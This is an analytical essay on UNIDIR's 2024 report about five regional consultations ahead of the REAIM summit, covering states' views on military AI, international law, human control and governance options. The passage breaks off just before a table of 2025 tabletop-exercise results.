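# UNIDIR's 2024 Report on Regional Consultations about Military AI

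## How the 2024 consultations were held and how the report was made

In *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (September 2024), Yasmin Afina summarizes what states said about military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) at five regional meetings between February and June of that year. Afina is a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva and funded by voluntary contributions. UNIDIR does research and brings governments together to talk, but it has no power to make rules.

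The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea convened the consultations before the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in Seoul in September 2024, so that each region's views could inform the summit. Afina's report records where the regions agreed and disagreed. Afina argues that recording the disagreements is useful because governments that understand one another's reasons are less likely to end up with conflicting rules.

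### The first summit

The REAIM summits go back to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit, held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, and South Korea co-hosted it. Some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The government also announced a Global Commission of experts to clarify what "AI in the military domain" means and how armed forces could use it responsibly.

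The summit ended with a non-binding Joint Call to Action, which REAIM (2023) issued in 25 numbered points. In the first sixteen, the endorsing parties mostly state what they recognise, such as that humans must remain responsible and accountable for decisions, or that adopting AI too late may bring a military disadvantage while adopting it without enough testing may cause inadvertent harm. In the last nine, they use verbs such as "invite", "encourage" and "welcome" to call for states to develop national strategies and principles, companies to share good practices, and researchers to study the effects. The document does not mention autonomous weapons, the subject of the Dutch motion. Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* that human rights experts and academics objected at the time that the statement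 had no legal force and left out concerns such as AI-guided drones.

That softness probably helped attract signatures. Javadi and Onderco (2024), in *What does global military AI governance need?*, count 57 endorsing states, including China and every member of the European Union except Austria and Ireland. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), gives the same number and adds that Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council not to endorse. Most states still had not signed, and some had not attended the summit. Iran, for one, complained that it had been excluded. The United States also surprised the organisers by launching its own Political Declaration on military AI on the last day of the summit. The two hosts used the regional consultations to keep REAIM going and to bring in governments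 from more parts of the world.

### Autonomous weapons and the rest of military AI

An autonomous weapon is commonly described as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention (Palayer and Bruun, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). For about a decade, most diplomacy on military AI concerned these weapons. Since 2023 it has widened to other uses, above all decision-support systems, which analyse data and give recommendations to a person who then decides.

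Mei Ching Liu explained the difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems in a June 2024 commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, using the example of Lavender, a system that Israel allegedly used in Gaza. Its developers trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then combined intelligence such as intercepted messages and social media data to estimate how likely a person was to belong to either group. Lavender did not fire at anyone, so it was not an autonomous weapon, although many commentators treated it as one. When an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, it may be hard to say whether the manufacturer, programmer, commander or operator is responsible. With decision support, a person, in theory, always makes the decision, so the legal concern is whether that person exercised any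 judgement or merely acted as a "rubber stamp", as critics alleged Lavender's operators did.

Both worries arise under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Among other things, it requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and take precautions before an attack. REAIM covers more than targeting, and Afina's list of applications also includes cyber defence, training, equipment maintenance, logistics and personnel management.

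When the consultations opened in February 2024, the established UN talks on military AI covered autonomous weapons and not much else. They took place in two forums. The first is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States have used it to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013. A group of governmental experts has led those talks since 2017 and works by consensus. Palayer and Bruun note that after more than ten years of talks, there was still no agreed definition of these weapons. The second forum is the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security and votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. Every UN member has a seat there, including states that never joined the CCW. The First Committee took up autonomous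 weapons in a 2023 resolution, but its resolution on the wider field of military AI came only after the Seoul summit.

### The five meetings

The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea organised all five consultations. The four held in person also had a co-host from the region and a local academic or military partner.

| Date (2024) | Place | Region | Co-hosts and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Singapore | Asia | Singapore; RSIS |
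| 23 May | Istanbul | South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | Türkiye; National Defence University of Türkiye |
| 30 May | Online | Europe and North America | None named |
| 6 June | Nairobi | Africa | Kenya; Kenya Defence Forces and National Defence University–Kenya |
| 14 June | Santiago | Latin America and the Caribbean | Chile and Costa Rica; Law Faculty of the University of Chile |

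Afina does not list the states that attended, but other sources name some of them. Defence and foreign affairs officials from 15 countries came to Singapore, according to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024). Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, adds that these countries included China, India and fellow members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. For Nairobi, Mwende (2024), in *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military*, counts 14 countries and names twelve African participants besides Kenya, including Egypt, Morocco, Namibia and South Africa but not Nigeria, Somalia or Sudan. *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, a submission to the UN by Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 13 Latin American and Caribbean states at Santiago, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia,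 Mexico, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago.

Africa has 54 UN member states, and Latin America and the Caribbean has 33. Any statement in the report about what "African states" generally want is therefore based on roughly a quarter of them. For Latin America and the Caribbean, the share is about two fifths.

The Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue ran a one-day forecasting exercise before each of the four in-person meetings, which is why the hosts describe two-day events. The participants and some additional observers worked through specific scenarios and discussed practical ways of responding to them. In one, a state buys an AI system from abroad for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Another concerned military decisions under high tension and time pressure. A third dealt with decision-support systems for law enforcement that had been trained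 on public databases and artificially generated data. Afina says the day was meant to give participants insight into the policy issues, but does not report how they responded to the scenarios.

The consultations themselves followed six questions, which in short were these:

- What are the region's most important challenges in using military AI responsibly?
- What helps or hinders regional and international cooperation?
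- How does the region see the application of international humanitarian law to military AI, and what stands in the way?
- How are states putting responsible AI into practice, and which good practices can they share?
- What should international discussions give priority to?
- What should be the next steps for governance?

Besides states, the consultations included experts from UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, research institutes such as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, universities and defence colleges, the Organization of Turkic States, and REAIM's Global Commission. Afina's list of attending organisations, which is not presented as complete, includes no companies.

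Unlike the other four meetings, the one in Santiago also covered what the report calls the wider security domain (law enforcement, border security and action against transnational organised crime). The organisers widened the scope to reflect the region's circumstances, since governments there worry more about criminal organisations than about war with their neighbours, and Costa Rica has no army. The wider scope makes international human rights law relevant as well as humanitarian law. Human rights law protects individuals' rights, including the right to life, in both peacetime and armed conflict. When police use AI to identify a suspect outside any armed conflict, they are bound by human rights law and domestic law, but humanitarian law does not apply.

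### The report as evidence

Afina's report is one informed observer's summary of the consultations. UNIDIR presents it as its "main reflections on the key takeaways" from the meetings, and according to a note at the front, the author is solely responsible for the views in it. Five people reviewed the text, two of them from UNIDIR. The report doesn't include a transcript, a list of interventions or a tally of positions.

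Afina attributes most views to "some", "many", "certain" or "a number of" states without defining these words. Among 15 delegations, "a number of states" might mean three or ten. Afina writes that compliance with international law is a central concern for the "overwhelming majority" of states across regions, which may well be right, but a reader cannot check it. It is also unclear how the summary treats delegations that stayed silent, or how much of what it attributes to "states and experts" came from the experts. Afina rarely names the states that held a view. One exception is the passage on how to proceed with governance, which gives Brazil, Chile and Mexico as examples of one approach in Latin America and Costa Rica as an example of another.

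The agenda also shaped the answers. The organisers asked every region about humanitarian law and regional cooperation, so both were likely to turn up among the points on which the regions converged. The preparatory exercise may also have made the answers more alike, because the same organisation had taken four of the five groups through its scenarios the day before. A theme that the questions left out therefore deserves more weight. Human rights law does not appear in any of the six questions, yet Afina found it prominent in both Africa and Latin America. The Latin American case is weaker, because participants discussing policing and borders were bound to raise human rights law sooner than participants discussing armed forces. Some of the contrast between Santiago and the other meetings must come from this difference in subject.

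The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea convened the consultations, and both help to fund UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, which produced the report. The other funders are Czechia, Germany, Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Microsoft. Nothing in the text suggests that the two governments steered its findings, and Afina records views they cannot have welcomed. For example, some states insisted that talks on military AI stay inside the UN, and REAIM is outside it. But the conveners had an interest in hearing that the consultations were worthwhile, and UNIDIR had an interest in how the report described its own work. Afina reports that states supported the institute's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, a forum for governments, companies and researchers, and that certain states "expressly commended" its training for diplomats. This praise is hard to assess without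 names or numbers.

An observer who sat through all five meetings can report which positions exist, what reasons states give for them, and which concerns come up in one region and hardly at all in another. A few clear statements are enough for this. The report cannot establish how many governments hold a view or how firmly they hold it, and it doesn't indicate how any of them would vote. What a delegate says in a workshop also may not be settled national policy.

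Leaving out the names also helps the discussion. Officials who know that their remarks will not be linked to their country can try out a position, or admit that their armed forces lack trained staff and depend on foreign suppliers, with less risk of embarrassing their government or informing a rival. This presumably matters in a meeting that includes both China and India. Diplomats often use the Chatham House rule for this purpose, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. UNIDIR applied that rule to its exchanges with companies at the 2026 REAIM summit. Afina does not mention such a rule for the 2024 consultations, but readers of the report generally cannot tell who said what either.

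Signed documents can supply some of what is missing. In its submission to the UN, Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for controls to stop irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI. This fits Afina's account of fear in the region that the technology will reach armed groups and criminals. Such comparisons are possible only for states that have published their views.

Outside commentators have discussed the consultations more than the report. In RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), Manoj Harjani argues that inclusiveness was perhaps the consultations' most important feature, because smaller and poorer countries got a chance to speak and work out their own positions. He suggests making the consultations permanent. Harjani's institute co-organised the Singapore meeting, so the praise is not impartial, but it is plausible, at least for the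 states that were invited.

For the next round of consultations, in 2025, UNIDIR changed parts of the method and acted as facilitator. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) names the Republic of Korea and Spain as funders of the study itself. Each meeting now included a tabletop exercise, open to companies, academics and civil society, in which participants worked through a fictional scenario. This allowed Afina to publish numbers, alongside the summary of the discussions, showing which assurances participants would want before buying particular AI systems.

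## What states agreed on and how regions interpreted it

In all five consultations, states expected AI to be useful to their armed forces, worried about many of the same dangers, and wanted military AI to comply with international law. Afina groups the shared views into six points of "nuanced convergence", meaning that most or all regions hold them but interpret or rank them differently. They are the opportunities of responsible military AI, international law and ethics, the human element, engagement with industry and civil society, regional dialogue, and capacity-building.

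### The uses states wanted

Afina lists nine military uses of AI. Six are operational: surveillance and reconnaissance, target recognition and decision support, electronic warfare, information warfare, cyber operations, and uncrewed vehicles, including swarms. The other three are training, maintenance and administration. Speed and volume were the main attractions. A computer vision program can search drone footage for targets faster than a person can, and a naval surveillance system can collect and process data continuously.

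Some states already had such systems in service. Some African navies used AI-enabled surveillance to counter piracy and track cross-border organised crime. In Latin America and the Caribbean, AI helped understaffed cyber defence teams keep up with increasingly sophisticated attacks by armed groups and criminal organisations. Türkiye, Iran and China were selling drones with increasingly autonomous functions, and these drones were in use in various conflicts. Asian states were interested in autonomous functions for naval equipment partly because communication links are hard to establish on the high seas, so a vessel cannot always wait for instructions.

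States also generally agreed that AI could reduce some of the humanitarian harm of war if armed forces used it for that purpose. This was mostly a hope. Afina notes that evidence about the concrete effects of AI in defence was still limited, and gives no results from the African or Latin American systems. In the 2025 consultations, some participants gave the more specific example of image recognition that helps soldiers tell civilians from combatants, according to Afina's 2026 report. They saw this as a benefit only if the systems proved reliable in helping soldiers comply with the law, which is a stricter test than working as designed.

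### The risks and their order

The 2024 list of risks has 13 entries, which fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Characteristics of AI; availability of reliable data; interoperability and integration; cyber risks | A system trained on foreign data performs badly in local conditions |
| Security | Accessibility; misuse; conflict and security dynamics; disruption of the information environment; escalation | A false early warning provokes a military response |
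| Legal | Compliance with international law and ethics | An army buys a system off the shelf and cannot tell whether it can use it lawfully |
| Social | Economic and social effects; structural risks such as biased data and scarce resources; overdependence and technical illiteracy | Untrained commanders trust a system's output too much |

The best-known technical risk is the "black box" problem, meaning that often nobody can explain how a system arrived at a particular output. States that buy from abroad also face the risks that the supplier tested the system to different standards, that the system won't work with their older equipment, and that they have little local data to check it against. Asian states therefore insisted on thorough acceptance tests before putting imported systems into service.

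Cheap commercial products and free open-source models give poorer states capabilities they could not otherwise afford, but armed groups can get them too. States wanted controls on misuse that would not unfairly disadvantage governments with few resources. In 2025, participants suggested end-user agreements and a licensing system that classifies AI systems by risk.

Regions shared most of these worries but ranked them differently, as did states within each region. In Africa, some states prioritised the possibly existential danger of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Others thought this less relevant to their region, where no state has nuclear weapons. In Asia, some states were most concerned about misuse by "malicious" actors, others about the humanitarian harm AI might cause, and others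 about strategic and nuclear stability. Latin American and Caribbean states stressed the spread of AI to armed groups and organised crime, and its effects on human rights and the UN's development goals.

The order matters because different priorities suggest different policies. A government that mainly fears misuse will want to keep the technology away from certain buyers, while one that mainly fears humanitarian harm will also want limits on how regular armed forces use it. States in Asia did not necessarily see these aims as incompatible.

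The rankings had changed by 2025. African states now focused heavily on armed groups, and a number of states in West Asia and the Middle East expressed deep concern about AI and nuclear weapons. They did so at a regional meeting in Islamabad, a month after fighting between India and Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons. The previous meeting, in Istanbul, had covered a different set of countries, including South East Europe, so the change may reflect which countries took part as well as any change in their views.

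### What "responsible" means

Every region agreed that states should pursue the opportunities responsibly, but they did not agree on what "responsible" means. Instead of defining the term, Afina lists nine elements that came up across regions. These leave open whether a responsible army may use AI to kill more effectively. They include preserving the human element, complying with the law, maintaining accountability throughout a system's life, governing data, and taking care with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications.

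In 2025, states disagreed openly about what "responsible" military AI meant, which suggests that their earlier agreement was partly just on the word. Some, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, welcomed AI for logistics, humanitarian support and peacekeeping but objected to treating greater lethality as an opportunity, which they thought contradicted the idea of responsibility. Others argued that, given the nature of today's warfare, developing and using military AI was itself the responsible course, provided that states complied with international law. Many states had already called adoption a necessity in 2024.

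### International law and ethics

States wanted developers to take international law into account from the design stage onwards, which means translating legal rules into technical requirements. They also wanted international law to guide procurement, since many of them expected to buy AI systems rather than build them. States with few resources asked for guidance documents and examples of good practice.

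Outside Africa and Latin America, states mostly discussed humanitarian law, and they tended to ask what it permits and how to comply with it. Latin American and Caribbean states began from the law's purpose, which is to limit the effects of war and protect civilians, and the prevailing view there was that AI makes war even less humane. The two approaches can lead to different questions about the same rule. Under the rule on proportionate civilian harm, for example, a state taking the first approach would ask whether AI can help a commander assess proportionality correctly, while a state taking the second might also ask whether leaving part of that assessment to a machine is compatible with protecting civilians at all.

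African states gave human rights a large role, drawing on the *African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights*, the continent's main human rights treaty. This let them consider the wider social and economic effects of military AI as well as the conduct of soldiers. Asian states stressed realistic monitoring and enforcement, informed by technical experts, and many thought AI raised unresolved questions about maritime law. States from South East Europe to Central Asia were particularly worried about how to apply the law to armed groups and companies.

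States generally saw ethics as a complement to law. They mentioned principles such as traceability, explainability, fairness and humanity, but did not agree on which ones were essential.

### Human control and the commander's responsibility

States generally agreed that people must remain accountable for what armed forces do with AI and that this requires some human judgement and oversight, but they disagreed about how much. A system has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve each action, and "on the loop" if a person supervises and can step in.

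Some states argued that keeping a human in the loop may be neither feasible nor desirable in some circumstances, such as cyber defence. AI can detect and respond to unusual network activity much faster than people can, and waiting for human approval might lose that advantage. But states also held that commanders always remain responsible for military operations, including cyber operations.

These positions are compatible if the commander is answerable for the decision to deploy the system. The commander then needs to understand what the system can and cannot do, so states treated training as part of the human element. But criminal law generally requires some fault, and a well-trained commander may be blameless when a system fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. Some states in several regions wanted to explore whether companies, and even individual developers, could bear responsibility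 for such incidents.

By 2025, many participants had concluded that no single rule for human involvement would work. They thought the right form depends on the application, and that decision-support systems and cyber operations may need quite different arrangements. They also noticed that lawyers, engineers and policymakers meant different things by "the human element". Some asked whether pressing a button counts as human involvement.

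### Companies and civil society

States generally agreed that they needed to talk to companies, researchers and civil society. Companies know how the systems work, but developers may not know the legal obligations of the armed forces they supply. Some states in Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean also wanted companies to consider their own legal position. Under humanitarian law, civilians lose their protection from attack while they directly participate in hostilities. If developing a system for a war effort counted as direct participation, its developers could become lawful targets. Small firms in particular may have nobody in-house to advise them on this.

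States disagreed, both within and between regions, over whether companies should take part in formal deliberations. Some regarded making norms and policy as a sovereign prerogative, so they wanted states alone to develop, negotiate and adopt rules, and companies, academics and civil society to help implement them. Others considered outside input essential and wanted it built into the formal process. Several states discussed multilateral talks on cyber security as a possible model, in which industry representatives can contribute expertise while states keep the power to decide.

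Non-state groups already had some access to intergovernmental discussions of military AI. According to *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025), the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons lets civil society and research laboratories participate actively unless states object, and generally gives them dedicated time to speak. At the REAIM summits, companies and academics led sessions alongside the intergovernmental part. The UN has also invited written views from non-state bodies, though Afina and Persi Paoli find too little transparency about how much these views influence the final reports. Organisations from poorer countries may struggle to pay for travel to Geneva or to prepare a submission, which the UN sometimes accepts only in English.

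The 2024 dispute was therefore more about how closely outsiders could be involved in drafting rules than about whether they could speak. A year later, participants in all regions recognised that companies' choices about design, data and testing play a decisive part in shaping military AI. Afina reports that participants increasingly saw structured engagement with industry as necessary. A significant number of states still doubted that it would be effective and worried about their sovereignty.

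### Regional dialogue and capacity-building

States in every region wanted to keep talking to their neighbours about military AI, to supplement global talks. African states attached the most importance to this. They considered attention to local conditions essential to any solution and wanted a common continental position. Many were waiting for the African Union's Continental AI Strategy before completing their own strategies. African ministers adopted the continental strategy on 17 June 2024, eleven days after the Nairobi consultation. Some African representatives also proposed technical working groups on matters such as data quality and computing power.

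Elsewhere, regional cooperation built on existing alliances and investments. NATO members valued the alliance's own AI strategy, and some were interested in a NATO regulator that could enforce legal and ethical requirements and conduct independent investigations. Gulf states had a joint AI investment programme that included military uses. "Dialogue" could thus mean anything from exchanging information to setting up an enforcement body. Afina and Persi Paoli add that regional meetings take a lot of money and staff, and that participants want the purpose of the meetings to be clearer.

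Capacity-building means giving people and institutions the skills and resources to handle the technology. States wanted training for commanders, operators, and the officials who buy and evaluate systems. They also wanted companies to be trained in international law. Latin American and Caribbean states had found the Organization of American States' cyber security training very useful and wanted similar programmes on AI. A number of states from South East Europe to Central Asia were interested in joint exercises with industry and other outsiders.

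Governments started from very different positions. Some had teams working only on AI, while in many armed forces the same staff covered AI, other emerging technologies and cyber security. African states saw capacity-building as more than training people to use imported products safely. They hoped stronger institutions and regional cooperation would help them develop local systems and depend less on Western technology.

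### Armed groups seen from three regions

Non-state armed groups came up in all five consultations. Such groups could use generative AI to write malware, or adapt commercial drones for attacks. Participants from Africa, the region from South East Europe to Central Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean raised the subject consistently, but Afina finds that their legal concerns differed by region.

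The differences are easier to see in an example. Suppose an armed group adds AI target recognition to cheap drones and attacks a town. The government then uses AI to search phone records and camera footage for the attackers.

The scale of the violence partly determines which law applies. If an armed group is organised and the fighting is intense enough, the violence counts as a non-international armed conflict, and humanitarian law allows government forces to attack the group's fighters because they are fighters. Below that threshold, police may kill only as a last resort to protect life. A program like Lavender, which identifies people as members of a group, could therefore help to establish a lawful target in an armed conflict, but membership alone would never justify a killing by police below the threshold.

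African states would start with the rights of the people in the town. Afina cites an estimate of more than 30 non-international armed conflicts on the continent, but the African Charter also applies outside armed conflict. It guarantees everyone's rights without distinction of any kind, including ethnic group and political opinion, which matters if the government's search program singles out one community. Article 23 also gives "all peoples" a right to national and international peace and security, which Afina links to the experience of colonial rule. The African Court's *Article 23* gives the full text, which also requires states to ensure that nobody uses their territory as a base for terrorist activities against the people of another member state. If the drones came from across a border, the neighbouring government could be asked whether it had met that duty. African states would also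 consider effects on trade and on economic and social rights.

States in the region from South East Europe to Central Asia would concentrate on holding the group to account. They had no doubt that humanitarian law binds armed groups once violence reaches the threshold of armed conflict, but they worried about enforcing it, a problem that predates AI and that they expected AI to make worse. In the hypothetical case, investigators would have to reach the town, recover the drones and work out who had launched them, and someone would have to be willing to prosecute. If the targeting program had malfunctioned, its maker might also be responsible. These states gave priority to research on enforcing the law, including in "grey zone" operations such as cyberattacks that fall between peace and open conflict. They also wanted to consider compensation for civilian victims.

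For Latin American and Caribbean states, the attackers would more likely be a criminal organisation, and responding would be a job for the police. Their main legal concern would be the limits on the state's own conduct, above all the right to life. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), states may not suspend this right even in armed conflict. Human rights treaties commonly prohibit "arbitrary" killing, so if police shot a suspect whom the program had identified, the question would be whether the killing complied with domestic law and international standards. Afina also quotes the committee's view that states must always consider the right to life when they develop, buy or use weapons. It is unclear whether delegates in Santiago cited the committee or Afina supplied the legal background.

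The three approaches overlap on human rights law. African and Latin American states both rely on it, and states from South East Europe to Central Asia acknowledged that it applies below the threshold of armed conflict. The approaches differ in what each region would want an international agreement to cover: the wider effects on society, ways to hold armed groups to account, or limits on the state's own use of force.

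Some regions count action against organised crime as part of the military domain, while others call it law enforcement, so an agreement on "military AI" might cover a government's use of AI against organised crime in one country but not in another. This matters in practice to smaller Caribbean states, which have consented to major states' operations against crime on their territory. These operations often use AI, but the smaller states are frequently told little about how. They therefore cannot hold anyone accountable, and Afina suggests transparency standards for such operations.

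## What states wanted done and what the report recommended

Afina lists five points on which states differed: local contexts, regulatory approaches and legal traditions, risk rankings, resources, and the "desired endgame", meaning the rules and forums they ultimately wanted. Local contexts and risk rankings mostly explain why governments worry about different things. Resources, regulatory approaches and endgames more directly affect what governments can and will agree to.

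### Resources and national policy

Some states already had formal institutions, such as centres of excellence, for training people in military AI, which others could not yet afford. Capacity also varied within governments, so ministries of the same state often took different or even competing approaches. Some governments were already reviewing their military AI strategy while others were still writing their first.

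These gaps affect diplomacy. Most states considered a national strategy important for setting out their own interpretation of the law, so a government without one may have no settled position to bring to a negotiation. According to Afina, states without a national policy in the 2025 consultations gave that lack as one reason for not endorsing REAIM's documents. Some had no ministry formally responsible for the subject. Separate invitations to different ministries of the same government sometimes caused tension between them.

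### The desired endgame

All the states at the 2024 consultations agreed that armed forces should develop and use AI responsibly, but they disagreed about how to ensure this. Some wanted a new treaty on military AI. Others wanted to deal with autonomous weapons first, because states had already worked on that issue for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Several thought both efforts could proceed at the same time, and others considered existing international law sufficient.

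The choice affects which systems new rules would cover. An agreement on autonomous weapons would not apply to a decision-support program like Lavender, which leaves the decision to a person. A treaty on all military AI could cover both, but its drafters would also have to decide how to treat logistics and personnel software.

States that wanted new rules on autonomous weapons also disagreed about where to put them. The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and some states wanted to add one on autonomous weapons. Fourteen CCW members, nine of them Latin American, had submitted a draft in May 2023. Critics of this route pointed out that many states have never joined the CCW, and wanted rules that covered more than lethal autonomous weapons. The CCW's expert group also works by consensus, so a single state can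 block a text.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*, describe growing support in that group for a two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and restrict all others. They have not agreed on which weapons belong in which tier. In September 2025, 42 CCW members said they were ready to negotiate an instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. Others maintained that existing law was enough.

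States also disagreed about whether to hold talks inside or outside the UN. Supporters of outside forums valued their flexibility and inclusivity, while opponents feared they would jeopardise the UN's work. Either kind of forum could be called inclusive. REAIM, which is outside the UN, gives companies and researchers a larger part, but its hosts decide which governments to invite, and in 2025 a few states asked how the hosts chose. Every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly and knows its rules of procedure in advance.

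### Regional preferences

African states generally prioritized a regional instrument, perhaps even over an international one. They expected global rules to remain general, regional rules to be more detailed, and national rules to be the most specific about implementation. African governments might also agree among themselves on points that the rest of the world would not accept.

African states had a precedent in cyber security, where the African Union already had a common position on how international law applies. The African Union Peace and Security Council (2024) referred to that position in a communiqué on AI a week after the Nairobi consultation. In March 2025 the council called for a common African position on AI and an African Charter on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by Amani Africa, a think tank that follows the African Union. Some African governments wanted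 global rules as well as regional ones. In April 2024, members of the West African bloc ECOWAS called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, as Palayer and Bruun report.

Afina describes two main blocs in Latin America and the Caribbean. One, which included Brazil, Chile and Mexico, concentrated on legal requirements and technical solutions, while the other, which included Costa Rica, emphasised the political process and setting norms. Afina considers the two approaches complementary but does not explain how the resulting rules would differ. All four countries were later among the 42 that were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, which suggests that the gap between them was small.

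Other states in the region wanted regulation but worried that prohibitions would hamper their fight against armed groups that use AI. This worry is harder to accommodate, because armed groups can ignore an agreement that governments have to follow.

States in Europe and North America were divided between binding and voluntary rules. Supporters of binding rules drew on the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses, although it exempts military systems. Opponents feared that overregulation would hamper innovation, and did not want a treaty or even a document that might lead to one.

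Some NATO members were interested in a regulator within the alliance with powers to investigate and enforce. It would have a supervisory board or authority, supported by selected experts from universities and industry, and would take account of the sensitivity of military operations. The report does not name these members or describe how others responded. NATO decides by consensus, so a government wary of regulation could block the idea.

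States from South East Europe to Central Asia generally accepted that military AI needs some form of regulation. A treaty was one option, but they also thought a code of conduct could be useful. The code might contain shared principles like those in NATO's AI strategy, including accountability for unintended consequences. Afina cautions that states that don't share an alliance would need tremendous effort, investment and political will to adopt such principles and put them into practice.

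Asian states disagreed about whether to ban certain uses of military AI. Some wanted to ban uses with a high humanitarian risk, such as highly destructive capabilities, but to allow and sometimes prioritise those intended only to "neutralize" an adversary. Others preferred to judge case by case, so that blanket bans would not rule out useful applications. A rule based on intention would be hard to apply, because "neutralize" could mean jamming a radar or killing its crew, and an army might use the same target-recognition software for both.

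### Which differences can coexist

Afina argues that such differences are not inherently harmful, and that some are desirable or even necessary because rules have to suit local conditions. On this view, states can have different rules without creating a fragmented system, as long as they coordinate internationally and understand the reasons for one another's policies.

This argument is convincing for differences of legal emphasis. One government can assess an AI system mainly under the African Charter and another mainly under humanitarian law without interfering with each other. If they want to use the system together, they can choose one that meets both standards. Africa's three levels of rules also fit the argument. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), which summarises states' written views, the Secretary-General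 likewise encourages regional measures to build transparency and confidence. Regional rules still require coordination, and Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism* includes a warning about emerging policy fragmentation within the African Union.

The dispute about a treaty is different, because states either have a global treaty on military AI or they don't. Supporters could conclude a treaty among themselves, as states did on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and those with the most advanced military AI might well stay out. Better understanding would not necessarily help either, because a government that opposes any step towards a treaty has more reason to reject a voluntary code once it learns that others see the code as such a step.

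Whether the choice of forum causes conflict depends partly on resources. Many states attend both REAIM and UN meetings, and a large foreign ministry can treat the two as complementary, but a small one has to choose. In 2025, a number of states told the organisers that they wanted to put the UN first, particularly where they lacked the money and staff to take a meaningful part in everything. They also worried that talks elsewhere would influence their national positions and international commitments.

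Afina's wording allows for some of this. Afina writes that differences will not lead to fragmentation "most of the time", "as long as" there is coordination and mutual understanding, and concedes that different priorities can cause friction and hinder consensus. These qualifications make the claim defensible but also fairly weak. Afina does not say which differences are exceptions, and the dispute about a treaty is surely one of them.

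The written views that 31 states sent to the UN in 2025 contain the same disagreements. Some states preferred a binding framework, while others saw no need for new legal measures at present. Several opposed the whole concept of norms, rules and principles of responsible use, even voluntary ones. Some thought the CCW expert group was the best forum for military AI in general, while others thought its mandate and membership made it unsuitable. Several wanted a dedicated UN process, which others considered inappropriate for the time being. Governments had already had several chances to hear one another's reasons, so a lack of understanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

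Governments can also cite the risk of fragmentation to oppose proposals they dislike. Russia did so in November 2024, when it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, arguing in part that the resolution would fragment existing processes such as the CCW talks.

### The five recommendations

Afina ends the 2024 report with five recommendations, described as "food for thought". None names a government or organisation to carry it out or sets a deadline. It would be much easier to check whether states had followed some of them than others.

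**Capacity-building and information exchange.** Afina recommends regular, formal meetings at which states share knowledge and good practice, including lessons from civilian AI. The meetings would cover technical matters such as data, computing power and integrating AI with existing equipment. Training would follow common standards, for example through certification, so that officers certified in different countries would have shown the same knowledge.

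It would be easy to check whether such meetings and certificates exist, but Afina does not suggest who would write the syllabus, set the examinations and pay for them. Participants in 2025 were more specific, proposing a neutral body within the UN to coordinate regional training and a UN-led index to measure each state's readiness and needs. UNIDIR took up one idea from 2024, the joint tabletop exercise, which Afina had reported as an interest of some states but had not included in the five recommendations.

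**Putting principles into practice.** States wanted to move beyond norms and political commitments, which requires diplomats and engineers to work together. Afina points to cyber diplomats' work with computer emergency response teams as a possible model. The specialists in these teams help organisations deal with cyberattacks and warn one another about software weaknesses. Diplomats can learn from them which rules would work in practice.

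Military AI has no obvious equivalent to these teams. Creating one would be difficult because an army that reports a failure in its targeting system may reveal the weakness to its enemies, whereas companies that use the same software benefit when one of them reports a flaw. In 2025, participants discussed incident reporting as a way to build confidence between states, drawing on practice in cyber security and shipping. Afina and Persi Paoli wrote that year that details of how regulation would be implemented were still "consistently missing".

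Afina also recommends evaluating AI systems and making them auditable, which means keeping enough records for an examiner to reconstruct what a system did and why. The 2025 tabletop exercise suggests that regions would disagree about who the examiner should be. Participants divided their votes among ten possible assurances. For decision-support systems, Afina gives these shares of each region's votes:

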